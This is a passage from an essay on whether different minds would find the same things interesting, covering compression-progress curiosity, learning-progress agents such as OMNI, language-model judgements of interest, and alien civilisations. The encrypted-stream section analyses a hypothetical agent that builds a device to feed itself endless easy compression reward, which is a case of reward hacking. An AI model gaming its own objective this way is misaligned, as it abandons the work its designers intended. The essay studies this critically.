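"What remains" is the length of the best description so far minus the complexity the search has reached. If the best description is 151 bits and the search has reached 50, then 101 bits remain. More progress is about 100 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and would save about 50 bits instead of 2. So under the algorithmic prior, the agent should expect roughly 2,500 times as much future progress from the same string with the same history as it would under the length prior.

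Under the first two priors, each additional bit of stagnation roughly halves the chance of another discovery, so 10 bits suggest a chance of about one in a thousand. But the formula omits a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length. For a string of 1,000 bits, this factor could cancel the entire effect of 10 bits of stagnation. The result is therefore more informative about long periods of stagnation than short ones.

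The speed prior is the most pessimistic because it assumes the agent would already have found any quick way to compress the string. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say this comes partly from the enormous running times in their theory, and that the decline would be milder over realistic times.

They also found that the time since the last discovery matters, but the number and size of earlier discoveries hardly do, provided the discoveries weren't tiny. Existing methods often go by the size of recent progress. If Herrmann and Schmidhuber are right, an agent choosing between two puzzles should usually prefer the one that gave it an insight more recently, even if the other gave it a larger insight some time ago.

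### Billions of small programs

To see whether the result holds over realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very different systems:

- about 120 million programs in 2-tag systems, which repeatedly remove letters from the front of a word and add others at the end
- about 34 million starting patterns for Rule 110, in which each cell in a row turns on or off according to its own state and its neighbours'
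- about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight instructions, of which they used seven.

They stopped any program that was still running after 100,000 steps. They compared the lengths and running times of programs that produced the same output, to measure how much an observer could shorten its description of that output by allowing more time. They then weighted the outputs by each of the three priors.

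In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement was still to come on average. Expected progress was greatest under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, it was higher than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

These systems have little in common except that each can in principle carry out any computation (given unlimited memory, which the Rule 110 test didn't have). The agreement between their results is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on one kind of computer. But the programs were tiny, and nobody knows whether what a mind encounters in the world resembles their outputs.

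The choice of prior therefore matters. In *Position*, an earlier version from January, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) warned that the link between past and future progress was "highly sensitive to the underlying distribution of objects". In the May version, they put more weight on the trends that held in all three systems, but still say that the details depend on the prior and that this needs more research.

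They suspect that none of the three priors suits the natural world very well. A biologist doesn't expect a century of steady discoveries to end because the last few years have been quiet. Living things and the weather seem to have regularities at many scales, and each discovery leads to new puzzles. In such a world, a long record of progress might be a better guide to future progress than the date of the last discovery. A mind that evolved there might reasonably keep looking where one from a simpler world would give up.

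One could also object that people judge a problem by its content, not just by how their work on it has gone. A mathematician may see at a glance that a conjecture is deep. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that this amounts to a more specific prior, which an agent builds as it learns the subject. They say the record of past progress is the only universal signal for an agent with no knowledge of the subject.

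This is a reasonable reply, but it limits how much agreement we can expect. Two minds might start with the same rule about when to give up, then rely on it less as each learned about its own surroundings. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that general intelligences may one day converge on a shared conception of interestingness, but they don't claim to have shown this. They also warn that what teaches a human something may not teach an artificial mind anything, which is one reason they doubt that language models trained on human writing can identify what a machine should study.

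Some researchers instead measure interest across a group of minds. One approach trains several predictors and treats a thing as interesting when their predictions about it differ. This can avoid the noisy TV problem, because predictors trained on enough static will all give it the same odds. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that such methods only spread the problem over more minds, since each mind still has to judge what is worth its effort.

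### Would two different minds measure the same length?

Description length depends on the language of the description. A rule that takes 60 bits in one programming language might take 500 in another. But a well-known theorem limits the disagreement. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any two universal computers U and V, meaning computers that can each run any possible program when suitably instructed, there is a constant c such that

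> |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U imitate V. U can run any of V's programs once it has the interpreter. The interpreter has a fixed length, so the shortest program for U is at most that much longer than the shortest program for V. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

If two minds are each at least as powerful as a universal computer, it seems they must agree on how simple everything is, to within a constant. This looks like strong support for a universal measure.

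However, the constant may be too large for this to help. Suppose the interpreters are 2,000 bits long. If the shortest program for a 1,000-bit string has 60 bits on one computer, the theorem guarantees only that the other computer needs no more than 2,060. That guarantee is useless, because the other computer could store the string uncompressed in about 1,000 bits. One mind might therefore find a remarkable pattern where the other found none. But if a rule of the same size generated a billion bits, both minds could compress them to a few thousand at most. So the theorem supports agreement about regularities in huge amounts of data, such as the laws of physics, but not about a melody or a joke.

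The constant has no upper limit that applies to all computers. For any particular string, someone could design a universal computer with a one-bit command for printing it. It is difficult to say which computer would be a fair choice, even though most people would call that one cheating. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that it is hard to single out any machine as the most basic.

The theorem also concerns the shortest possible description, whereas interest depends on the descriptions a mind can find in the time it has. No program can find the shortest description of every string. If two minds started from the same raw data and both found its shortest description, they would save the same number of bits, to within the constant. But one might take a minute and the other a million years, and they might make different discoveries along the way.

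Herrmann and Schmidhuber avoid depending on a particular computer by measuring time on a scale that is much the same for every computer. The scale uses the busy beaver function, which gives the longest running time, in steps, of any k-bit program that eventually stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times on the scale are far too long for any physical computer or mind. Their experiments with small programs are better evidence about minds with limited time, though they show a shared trend rather than agreement about individual strings.

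Even with unlimited time, two minds would have to start with the same data. The theorem compares descriptions of a single string, but a bat and a human in the same cave receive different signals and have different memories to connect those signals with. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow for memory by joining each new object to the observer's existing model and measuring how much better the two compress together than separately. The object may be pure noise, contain a pattern of its own, or reveal something about what the observer already knew. They regard the last case as the most interesting.

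The text of the Rosetta Stone is a fairly routine decree in honour of a king, written in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. The stone fascinated European scholars because they could read the Greek and had many Egyptian inscriptions they could not read. An alien that had no Egyptian inscriptions could apply the same measure of interest perfectly and find the stone of little interest.

### The encrypted stream

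At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber suggested that an agent that valued only compression progress would want to do science and make art. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky proposed an easier way for such an agent to satisfy itself. It could build a device that encrypts a long, regular stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key, shows the agent the result and then reveals the key.

Suppose the stream is a million 1s, and the key is 256 random bits that the device hides at first. The encrypted stream looks like noise, and the agent can't guess the key, so it has to store about a million bits. When it gets the key, it can replace those bits with the key and a short note that the message was all 1s. This saves more than 999,000 bits, roughly a thousand times as much as discovering the rule behind the 1,000-bit string. The device can then pick a new key and start again. The agent can keep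 making progress forever, because it can't compress each new stream until it learns that stream's key.

A scientist might work for years to find a law that saves as many bits as the device does. So once an agent that only wanted to maximise its compression progress had built the device, it would have little reason to do science except to build more and faster ones.

Defining interest as a forecast doesn't help, because the agent can be almost certain that the next key will bring a large saving. Its last discovery is also always recent, so the forecast for the device stays high. Measuring interest by information gain reduces the reward, since the agent learns only 256 bits about each key. But the agent could still collect random keys forever, unless someone had ruled out hypotheses about keys.

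A more promising reply is to reward only discoveries that improve the agent's predictions of data it hasn't seen. An old key doesn't help with the next stream, so the agent would lose interest once it understood how the device worked. This also seems closer to human interest. Many people enjoy invented puzzles, but few would keep solving one whose answer was always a row of 1s.

The agent could respond by building a different device that invents an arbitrary rule, follows it just long enough for the agent to learn it, and then changes to another. Learning each rule would improve the agent's predictions for a while. To exclude this device too, the measure would have to favour certain regularities, perhaps those in nature or those that help with something else the agent wants. That would make it harder to argue that every mind should use the measure.

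Another reply is that curiosity was never meant to be an agent's only goal. Schmidhuber writes in the 2008 paper that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and that a curiosity drive is worth building in because it saves computing time when rewards are rare. An agent that also had to find food or cure diseases would do worse at those tasks if it watched encrypted streams all day. But then its other goals keep its curiosity directed at the world, and two agents with the same measure of interest but different goals could spend their time very differently.

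Yudkowsky's example shows how hard it is to foresee what would maximise a simple measure. Schmidhuber thought of science and art because that is how humans usually find new regularities, and humans have never had a machine that could supply a million bits of compression progress on demand. The example doesn't show that compression progress has no value, or that it plays no part in human curiosity.

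## What is peculiar to human interest

People would soon tire of Yudkowsky's encryption device, although they could make compression progress with it forever. Human interest therefore depends on more than how much there is to learn. A rule that rewards only learning leaves out

- a sense of which experiences count as the same
- the feeling of understanding something, which can come without real understanding
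- a special attraction to other people, status, danger and stories
- humour
- the amount of novelty a person wants, which varies a great deal.

### Breathing, thinking and *Super Mario Brothers*

Yudkowsky's criterion that an activity should teach you something you didn't already know seems to make breathing boring. *In Praise of Boredom* exempts things so simple that nobody could avoid repeating them, such as breathing and cell division, provided they support activities that aren't boring. It also exempts things that are part of who we are or what we value and are general enough to allow an immense variety of experiences. Yudkowsky's main example is thinking. A physicist who got bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence, and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet forum, would not make her life more interesting.

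Yudkowsky thinks people should look for novelty between these extremes, which he calls mid-level novelty. A level of *Super Mario Brothers* falls in the middle. Replaying it forever would be boring, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

This is an account of how boredom ought to work over a very long future. Yudkowsky expects that our present boredom responds to cruder things, such as how predictable an experience is and how much effort it seems to take.

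Some commenters thought a single exemption was enough, because people don't get bored with something that is only a means to an end. Players don't tire of making Mario jump as long as jumping gets them to new places, but if the button did nothing useful, they would stop pressing it after about ten jumps. A single exemption is simpler, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. In Geana's experiments, the game that displayed the answers bored students most, even though it was an easy means of earning points.

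### What counts as the same thing

How much novelty a mind finds depends on what it counts as the same thing. Imagine someone who plays video games 300 evenings a year. They own ten games with 30 levels each, and every evening they play a different level 20 times, with slightly different colours on each attempt.

| What counts as the same thing | Different things in a year |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same picture | 6,000 |
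| The same level | 300 |
| The same game | 10 |
| Any video game | 1 |

Four minds could all want one new thing every evening and still disagree about whether this year provided it, because they count new things differently. The mind that counts levels would be content. The one that counts pictures would get far more novelty than it wanted, and the one that treats all video games as the same would be bored from the second evening.

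Humans probably ignore the colours because a small change in shade doesn't affect what a player has to do, while a change in layout does. A mind that read the screen pixel by pixel might group the levels differently.

Whether a recoloured level teaches a player anything does not settle whether it counts as a new level. Recolouring usually teaches nothing, but if the colours changed according to a hidden rule, a player could learn the rule, and most players would still say they were stuck on the same level.

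Whether experiences seem the same also depends on how much a mind can see of its own workings. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that at first has no such access. Every game seems new to it because the opponents and positions are different. Then it becomes able to watch its code run, and sees itself using the same routines to evaluate positions and sort its options on every move. He admits to a small, unreasonable fear that fully understanding intelligence would spoil all novelty for him in this way.

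One commenter asked whether a magician loses interest in magic because he knows how the tricks work. Another pointed out that discoveries are out in the world, so understanding how you make them doesn't leave fewer to make. Yudkowsky thinks that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt its own workings from boredom, or stop perceiving them. Humans have never faced this choice, because we can't watch our own brains in such detail. An artificial mind might face it, and the learning criterion doesn't determine what it should choose.

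### When learning progress picks trivial tasks

Engineers have also had trouble with agents that keep learning variations of the same task. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to train agents that would keep learning new skills indefinitely. A common method is to give an agent more practice at the tasks where its success rate is changing fastest. But an agent trained this way might rearrange silverware forever, because it can learn each new arrangement.

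They tested the problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling *Minecraft*. They chose 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 trivial variants, such as collecting two pieces of wood. They also included 1,023 tasks the agent would always fail. An agent that practised tasks at random learned 3 of the 15 interesting ones. An agent guided by learning progress learned 9, but the trivial variants kept distracting it.

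For another agent, they gave the language model GPT-3 a list of what the agent could already do and asked which tasks people would find interesting to learn next. Whenever GPT-3 classed a task as boring, they cut that task's weight in the agent's practice schedule to a thousandth. If the agent were improving equally fast at all 105 learnable tasks, a schedule based on learning progress alone would give about 86 per cent of practice to the trivial variants. The reduced weights would cut this to about 0.6 per cent. This agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks. Counting the variants, it learned 82 tasks in total, compared with 55.

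The method also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks, or familiar tasks under new names, such as gathering wood instead of collecting it. In a successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model proposes new tasks but can't process the whole archive of earlier ones at once. The system therefore compares each proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and uses a model to judge whether the proposal is interestingly new, much as researchers check the literature before publishing.

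The results suggest that human judgements of sameness partly reflect efficiency. In Crafter, making a pickaxe opens up further tasks, while collecting a tenth piece of wood usually doesn't, so any agent that wanted many skills would have reason to treat the two differently. But an agent that cared about exact quantities might need to practise collecting each number. Zhang and colleagues chose which 15 tasks counted as interesting, in a game designed by people. GPT-3 could reproduce their choice, but that doesn't mean a mind with no human influence would choose the same tasks.

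### Thor and the physics of lightning

The psychologist Paul Silvia argued in *What Is Interesting?* (2005) that interest comes from judging that something is new or complex and that you can understand it. In one experiment, he gave some readers of an obscure poem a hint about its meaning. They felt better able to understand the poem and found it more interesting than readers without the hint did.

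This resembles the finding that infants look away from events that are very predictable or very surprising. But people may be wrong when they judge that they can understand something, and they can feel that they are learning from an explanation that teaches them nothing true.

Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, cite people's preference for the story of an angry Thor over the physics of lightning. This preference shows how far the feeling of interest can depart from usefulness. People can use physics, but not the Thor story, to work out how far away lightning struck and why a metal rod can protect a building. Sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so if thunder arrives nine seconds after the flash, the lightning was about three kilometres away.

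Yudkowsky argued in an earlier essay, *Occam's Razor* (2007), that anger seems simple to us because our brains already have complex machinery for understanding other people's emotions. A computer program for Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, would be far shorter than one for an angry god. A mind without our social machinery might therefore find the equations easier to understand than the god.

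The story also has a powerful person with a dangerous temper, and people are drawn to such subjects even when there is nothing to explain. In the 1990s, Robin Dunbar and colleagues listened to conversations in public places and found that people spent about two thirds of the time on social topics. In 2006, Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Dunbar passed short texts along chains of people, each of whom wrote down what they remembered for the next. Gossip and other information about relationships survived better than information about the physical world.

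Some of these interests are older than our species. In 2005, Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt found that male rhesus macaques would give up some fruit juice to look at pictures of high-ranking monkeys, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. Rank matters to any animal whose food and mates depend on it, and news of a predator is valuable to any animal that might be eaten. A mind that had backups of itself and no relatives or rivals would have less reason to care about rank or predators.

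Humour may be even more specific to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares note that scientists still disagree about why it evolved, and they think its role in human prehistory must have depended on many accidents. They accept that an AI might have a distant counterpart to a sense of humour, but they doubt that humans would understand its jokes.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment whether Yudkowsky had described human boredom or merely his own. He said many people are happy to keep winning with the same approach, year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. He thought that when they want something new, such as a new car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

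Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied to Hanson by asking whether these people eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Their lives may look much the same from a distance, but they aren't playing one level of one game over and over. This is partly another disagreement about sameness, since Hanson was comparing one year of a career with the next, while the reply was about meals and films.

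Other commenters argued that these activities are less repetitive than they seem. The one who thought *Mario Kart* players notice finer details said the same about people rewatching *King Kong*. Another suggested that *Mario Kart* stays fun because people play it with friends, whose company is a very complex source of novelty. But someone objected that if watching the same film repeatedly counts as novelty, the word no longer has its ordinary meaning.

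That objection is serious. If defenders of the learning criterion can always claim that a contented person must be learning something, no human behaviour could count as evidence against the criterion. A fair test would remove everything left to learn, for example by making every race identical, and see who kept playing. Geana's students soon left the games that displayed the answers, which suggests that few people enjoy pure repetition. But she tested only a small group of students, and hardly anyone would have chosen those games as a hobby.

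### How much people and cultures differ

People differ in how much novelty they want. In the 1960s, the psychologist Marvin Zuckerman began to measure what he called sensation seeking with a questionnaire. Its later versions ask about physical risks, new experiences, wild parties and how easily people get bored. Scores tend to be highest in the late teens and early twenties, and twin studies suggest that genes account for a substantial part of the variation. So even within one species, evolution has not given every individual the same appetite for novelty.

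The topics people ask about also vary by country. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, compared questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers. They divided the questions into 16 topics and treated more questions on a topic as a sign of greater interest. Family and entertainment ranked high in Argentina and Brazil, for example, while the arts and humanities ranked high in France and Germany.

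They also checked the questions against seven expectations from research on cultural differences, such as that Western countries would be more individualistic. The questions clearly fitted only two. One reason may be that people who post anonymously feel less pressure to follow local norms. The number of questions is also an imperfect measure of interest, because someone who asks how to mend a boiler may have no interest in boilers beyond getting theirs to work.

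This variation is strong evidence against the idea that all minds find the same things interesting. If people with very similar brains disagree about whether bowling is dull, we shouldn't expect agreement from aliens whose brains differ from ours. The variation is much weaker evidence against a universal criterion for interest, because a Brazilian and a German who ask about different topics may both be asking about whatever they expect to learn most from.

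Sensation seeking is harder to explain this way. Two people with the same knowledge may still differ in how much comfort or safety they would give up for a new experience. Both could follow the rule "prefer what you can learn from" but give it different weights. If another mind could give the rule almost no weight, knowing that it follows the rule would tell us little about how it would live.

### Asking language models what is interesting

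Several studies have compared human judgements of interest with those of language models. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate problems from school competitions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person rated 10 of the 18 problems, and 12 language models rated the problems too. Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 per cent of the variation in the average human ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups at random, one group's ratings accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the other's. So the best models predicted the human averages about as well as other humans did.

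The 18 problems included "What is 28 + 13?", added as an example of a dull problem. This may have raised the correlations, since any rater that recognised it as dull would have looked more human.

The models matched individual people less well than they matched the average. To compare the spread of ratings, Mishra and colleagues calculated how far, on average, the ratings in one set would have to move to match those in another. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points, while the distances between humans and single models ranged from 12.4 to 21.9. Combining four models reduced the distance from humans to 9.1. A varied group of models can therefore resemble a varied group of people even if no single model does.

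The models' ratings of interest also seemed to depend more on difficulty than people's did. Ratings of difficulty accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in ratings of interest for the average person, but more than 80 per cent for most of the models and more than 90 per cent for some. A model that simply rated harder problems as more interesting could agree with people about many competition problems, but it would overrate a problem that was hard and tedious.

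In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much various features make a problem interesting to them. When explaining their ratings of particular problems, they often chose as reasons a simple and elegant statement, an elegant solution, or a solution that needed no sophisticated techniques. The competitors disagreed widely about how much each feature mattered. But most models gave only one or two different answers about a feature, even when Mishra and colleagues asked 50 times.

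People and models agreed less about problems that language models had written. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones and collected 360 ratings from 30 people. People found many of the problems fairly interesting, but even the best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with their ratings, which could have been due to chance. The model-written problems also tended to differ in content from those in real competitions. Perhaps the models were good at judging competition problems because they had learned from people's discussions of similar ones.

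Models only partly agree with people about which pictures are interesting. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) first showed people 1,000 photographs one at a time and asked whether each was interesting. People said yes to nearly all of them, so Abdullahu and Grabner then asked 553 online workers which of two photographs was more interesting. Five workers judged each of the 2,500 pairs.

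In 36 per cent of the pairs, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the second picture even when the order was swapped. On the remaining pairs, it agreed with the human majority 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement rose to 74 per cent where at least four of the five workers had made the same choice. In one pair, all five workers preferred a photograph of a bird, while GPT-4o consistently preferred a metal sculpture of an insect. Abdullahu and Grabner suggest that the workers may not have looked closely enough to see that the insect was a sculpture.

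They also told GPT-4o to answer as men and women of different ages from North America or Africa. It made the same choices for every description on the 116 pairs where picture order didn't affect the answers.

Borah and colleagues found a similar lack of variety. They asked models to answer as someone from each country and rank the 16 topics by how curious people there would be about them. The average correlation with the human rankings ranged from −0.29 to 0.17 across models, and most models did slightly worse than chance. The models generally put family and music near the top, although people had asked more about the arts, beauty and business.

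All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict human tastes better. But better predictions would not much strengthen the case that human interests are universal.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Language models learn from human writing, in which people often say what they find interesting or boring. Zhang and colleagues designed *OMNI* to use this.

We learn little about other minds when a model trained on human writing agrees with us about what is interesting. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that other minds widely share human interests. If they do, the model has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with us. If they don't, it still has a 90 per cent chance, because it learned from us. Its agreement should therefore raise your estimate to only about 51 per cent.

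Suppose a capable mind had never encountered anything made by humans. It might have a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with us about what is interesting if our interests were widely shared, and a 5 per cent chance if they weren't. If you started with a 50 per cent estimate that our interests are widely shared, its agreement should raise that to about 92 per cent.

We can learn more from where the models disagree with people than from where they agree. Although the models had every opportunity to learn human tastes, most still treated interest as nearly the same as difficulty. This suggests that a mind can learn to make many of our judgments about what is interesting without learning the criterion we use to make them.

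One agent in *OMNI* followed learning progress alone, with no language model to guide it, which makes it closer to an independent mind. It spent much of its practice on trivial variations. This is some evidence that a drive to learn doesn't produce human tastes by itself, though the agent was very simple and humans had written its list of tasks.

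## What can be inferred about alien civilisations

Nobody has found an alien civilisation whose interests we could compare with our own. *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs* describes a disagreement about how much we can say about alien minds in the meantime. Baird conceded in 1987 that the study of alien psychology would have to wait for first contact, while Harrison and Elms proposed in 1990 to go ahead with "disciplined speculation". To be disciplined, such speculation has to rely on constraints that would apply to any species that builds technology.

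### Problems that every species would face

An evolved species on any planet faces scarcity and uncertainty, so it has reason to learn. A species that builds radio transmitters must also have learned a good deal about nature. Hoevelmann (2009), in *Conjectures about Extraterrestrials*, argues that aliens we knew nothing about would be "maximal strangers", and that we might not even recognise that they were acting. But he thinks solid evidence of advanced technology would justify reasonable conjectures about their science.

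The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that aliens would think enough like us to hold a conversation, provided they wanted to cooperate. He admitted that his arguments were very weak.

He called one of them the economics argument. Every problem-solver has limited resources, so it needs economical ways to represent objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible subsets. A mind that didn't group some features together as objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience.

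Minsky's other argument was that simple ideas are scarce. He and his student Daniel Bobrow once set out to examine all possible computer programs, starting with the simplest. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or looped. The few that did anything interesting were all, in effect, counting, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that programs that do something similar but not identical to counting must be far more complicated.

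Minsky thought that any mind searching through simple ideas would arrive at ordinary arithmetic, and perhaps at some of our ideas about causes and economics, because there are very few small sets of rules. Only 2,046 strings are between one and ten bits long, so no language can express more than 2,046 different sets of rules in ten bits or fewer. If you slightly change the consequences of a simple rule, usually no simple rule will produce the new consequences. For example, if 139 and 145 were the same number, their difference, 6, would equal zero, and 4 + 5 would equal 3. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but it doesn't work for ordinary counting.

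This argument is good for counting but weaker for anything more complex. Minsky himself expected it to fail for complicated things, which can have many alternatives. He also warned that we are poor judges of which ideas are simple, since standing on two feet feels easy to us but might astonish some aliens. Even if every civilisation discovers arithmetic, most of its members might be bored by it, as Minsky remarked most children are, so the argument supports shared knowledge much more than shared interests.

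The historian of astronomy Steven Dick has proposed an Intelligence Principle, which holds that maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence is "the central driving force of cultural evolution", and that a society able to improve its intelligence will do so. Competition could lead societies to keep increasing their knowledge, because one with better ships and medicine can displace its neighbours or be copied by them. But a society that wants knowledge in order to compete has no reason to prefer interesting knowledge to dull knowledge.

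*The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis*, a philosophy paper that quotes Dick, argues that aliens would seek information because it helps them survive and acquire resources. It argues that they would also want new experiences for their own sake, since even modestly intelligent creatures seem to. But all those creatures live on Earth, and many may have inherited their tendency to explore from the same ancestors.

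### Different senses, different questions

Some writers, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, have argued that aliens must share our science because they live under the same laws of physics. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher called this the "one-world one-science" argument and rejected it. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he held that science results from an interaction between nature and the investigators, so different investigators would produce a different science. Aliens would probably formulate their science differently, study different subjects and use different concepts.

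A species that evolved in an ocean under thick ice would have no astronomy until it drilled through, but it might know far more than we do about currents and pressure. If it had no solid objects to handle, it might base its mechanics on flows instead of bodies. Its science and ours could both be correct, but each might be little help with the questions the other species studied.

In *Science is indeed special*, Keaton (2017) imagines the inhabitants of a cold, dark planet who are so small that they can see single photons and feel single atoms. In their world nothing happens gradually, so they don't think of time as flowing. Human physicists needed more than two centuries after Newton to develop quantum mechanics, but these beings would presumably find quantum jumps too familiar to be exciting. They might instead be amazed to learn that a large enough object moves smoothly. They could share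 our criterion of interest and still find nearly the opposite things interesting, because they started from different experiences.

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher adds that intelligent beings need not develop science at all, and that many obstacles stand in the way. Swartz's *Beyond Experience* (2001) supports this with examples from human history. People took thousands of years to adopt a symbol for zero, and two thousand years after Euclid to invent a different geometry. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but Leibniz was not also working out Newton's mechanics. Swartz concludes that none of these achievements was inevitable.

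His examples show that a discovery can take a very long time, but not that it might never happen. Maya scribes developed a symbol for zero without contact with Asia or Europe, and people began farming independently in several parts of the world. Inventions that solve a common problem seem to recur, at least among humans.

Swartz is more convincing about art. He points out that a piano suits a creature with ten fingers, two feet, an upright posture and ears that respond to a certain range of sounds. Even if aliens share our physical laws, they might be unable to follow the separate lines in polyphonic music, and their art might not move us at all.

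### What a civilisation knows and what it cares about

We can infer from a civilisation's tools what it must have discovered, but not which subjects it cares about. The physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner ask how we know that aliens even want to understand the universe (*What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*). In *Do aliens do physics?*, Whiteson (2026) considers whether aliens could develop technology without theoretical understanding.

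Humans have sometimes used a technology before they understood how it worked. Brewers fermented beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work such engines could do. Radio was different, because Heinrich Hertz produced the first radio waves in the laboratory to test Maxwell's theory.

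Inventors would struggle to build a complicated device by trial and error alone. Suppose a transmitter has 20 parts, with ten options for each, and works only if every part is right. There are 10²⁰ possible designs, so a million inventors who each tested one design a day could need 270 billion years to try them all. If they understood the device well enough to test each part separately, they would need at most 200 tests. Trial and error would do better if partly correct designs worked a little, because the inventors could then improve them step by step. Evolution produced flight this way, but Minsky estimates that it took a trillion bird-years, whereas people managed it with hundreds of person-years of work.

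A civilisation with radio has probably investigated causes rather than just stumbling on one useful trick after another. This is good evidence that it gathers information, but it doesn't show that anyone there enjoys the science. Billions of people use phones without caring about the physics of semiconductors, and a whole civilisation could take the same attitude to everything it has built, leaving the research to a few specialists or to machines.

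### Yudkowsky's aliens

A civilisation could therefore master physics and still live in a way humans would find appalling. Yudkowsky imagines several possibilities in *In Praise of Boredom*.

In one possible civilisation, everybody plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, over and over. AIs that feel nothing might search for an even better game. The civilisation still gathers information, and its repetition serves a goal, as a paperclip maximiser's does, but the players don't want novelty for its own sake.

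The species that enjoys recoloured pixels does want novelty, but it counts each change of colour as something new. Minsky's point about objects suggests that evolution would rarely produce such a species, because an animal that treated every change of shade as a new situation would have to relearn everything whenever the light changed. To avoid this, the species would need a taste for novelty that distinguished between things the rest of its mind treated as the same.

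Yudkowsky says the species that tires of humanity after a day would, by contrast, have a civilisation that looked needlessly chaotic to us, since nobody would play one game for long enough to get good at it. Such a species probably couldn't build a radio telescope, which takes years of work on the same problem, unless its members could tolerate boredom for the sake of the result.

Aliens with no fear of a simple, repetitive life might instead turn themselves into what Yudkowsky calls orgasmium, matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. They would need to learn a great deal to do this, but afterwards they would have no use for information, except perhaps to keep themselves safe.

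Finally, a species might want a steady supply of new insights much as we do. Yudkowsky thinks we and they might then find each other's civilisations worth visiting as tourists. In terms he borrows from the novelist Orson Scott Card, this would make them "ramen" (aliens you can get along with) rather than "varelse" (aliens with whom there is no reason to try).

If each of these species has built advanced technology, the four claims about interestingness fare as follows.

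| Species | Gathers information | Avoids pointless repetition | Values novelty for its own sake | Finds interesting what humans do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its best game for ever | Yes, through its AIs | Yes | No | No |
| Enjoys recoloured pixels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tires of humanity in a day | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Becomes orgasmium | Yes, until it succeeds | Yes | No | No |
| Worth a mutual visit | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

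The last entry is "in part" because the two species would share a criterion but might not share favourite subjects. None of the five is a counterexample to the claims about information and pointless repetition. But Yudkowsky invented them to show what is possible, so we can't infer from them how common each kind would be.

### Who would get in touch?

Even if we heard from aliens, they might not be typical. When searches for extraterrestrial intelligence began in 1960, researchers hoped to find a beacon that an advanced civilisation had set up to welcome others, and only a civilisation that wanted to be noticed would build one.

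Suppose there are 1,000 technological civilisations, and 100 of them are intensely curious about other worlds. Each curious one has a 20 per cent chance of sending a signal that reaches us, while each of the other 900 has a 1 per cent chance. On average, we would hear from 20 curious civilisations and 9 others. About 69 per cent of the civilisations we heard from would be curious, compared with 10 per cent of those that exist. If we assumed that the first civilisation we heard from was typical, we would probably conclude, wrongly, that curiosity was normal.

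The bias towards finding curious civilisations depends on how we search. Astronomers now also look for traces that a civilisation might leave by accident, such as pollution or waste heat. If incurious civilisations left traces as visible as those of curious ones, this kind of search would give a much fairer sample.

A message addressed to strangers would be better evidence of curiosity than a visit. Aliens who came here or sent probes might be curious, but they could also want raw materials or a new home. The cheesecake eater would eventually reach Earth as it spread through its billion galaxies, but it would be interested in us only as ingredients. In the Strugatsky brothers' novel *Roadside Picnic*, alien visitors leave dangerous objects behind and depart, apparently without having noticed humanity. One character compares the objects to litter that animals puzzle over after a picnic.

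A probe might also outlast its makers' interest. *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis* describes probes that build copies of themselves from asteroid material. At an average of 1 per cent of the speed of light, they could spread from the centre of the Galaxy to its edge in about five million years, without any action by their makers after the launch. If one arrived here, we would know only that somebody once had a reason to send it.

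### The zoo hypothesis

*The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), by the radio astronomer John Ball, suggests that aliens may know about us and be deliberately staying silent, having set Earth aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. According to Universe Today, Ball was attacking the common assumption that older civilisations would want to talk to us. But he assumed instead that they would want to keep us as we are, and they would need a motive for that too.

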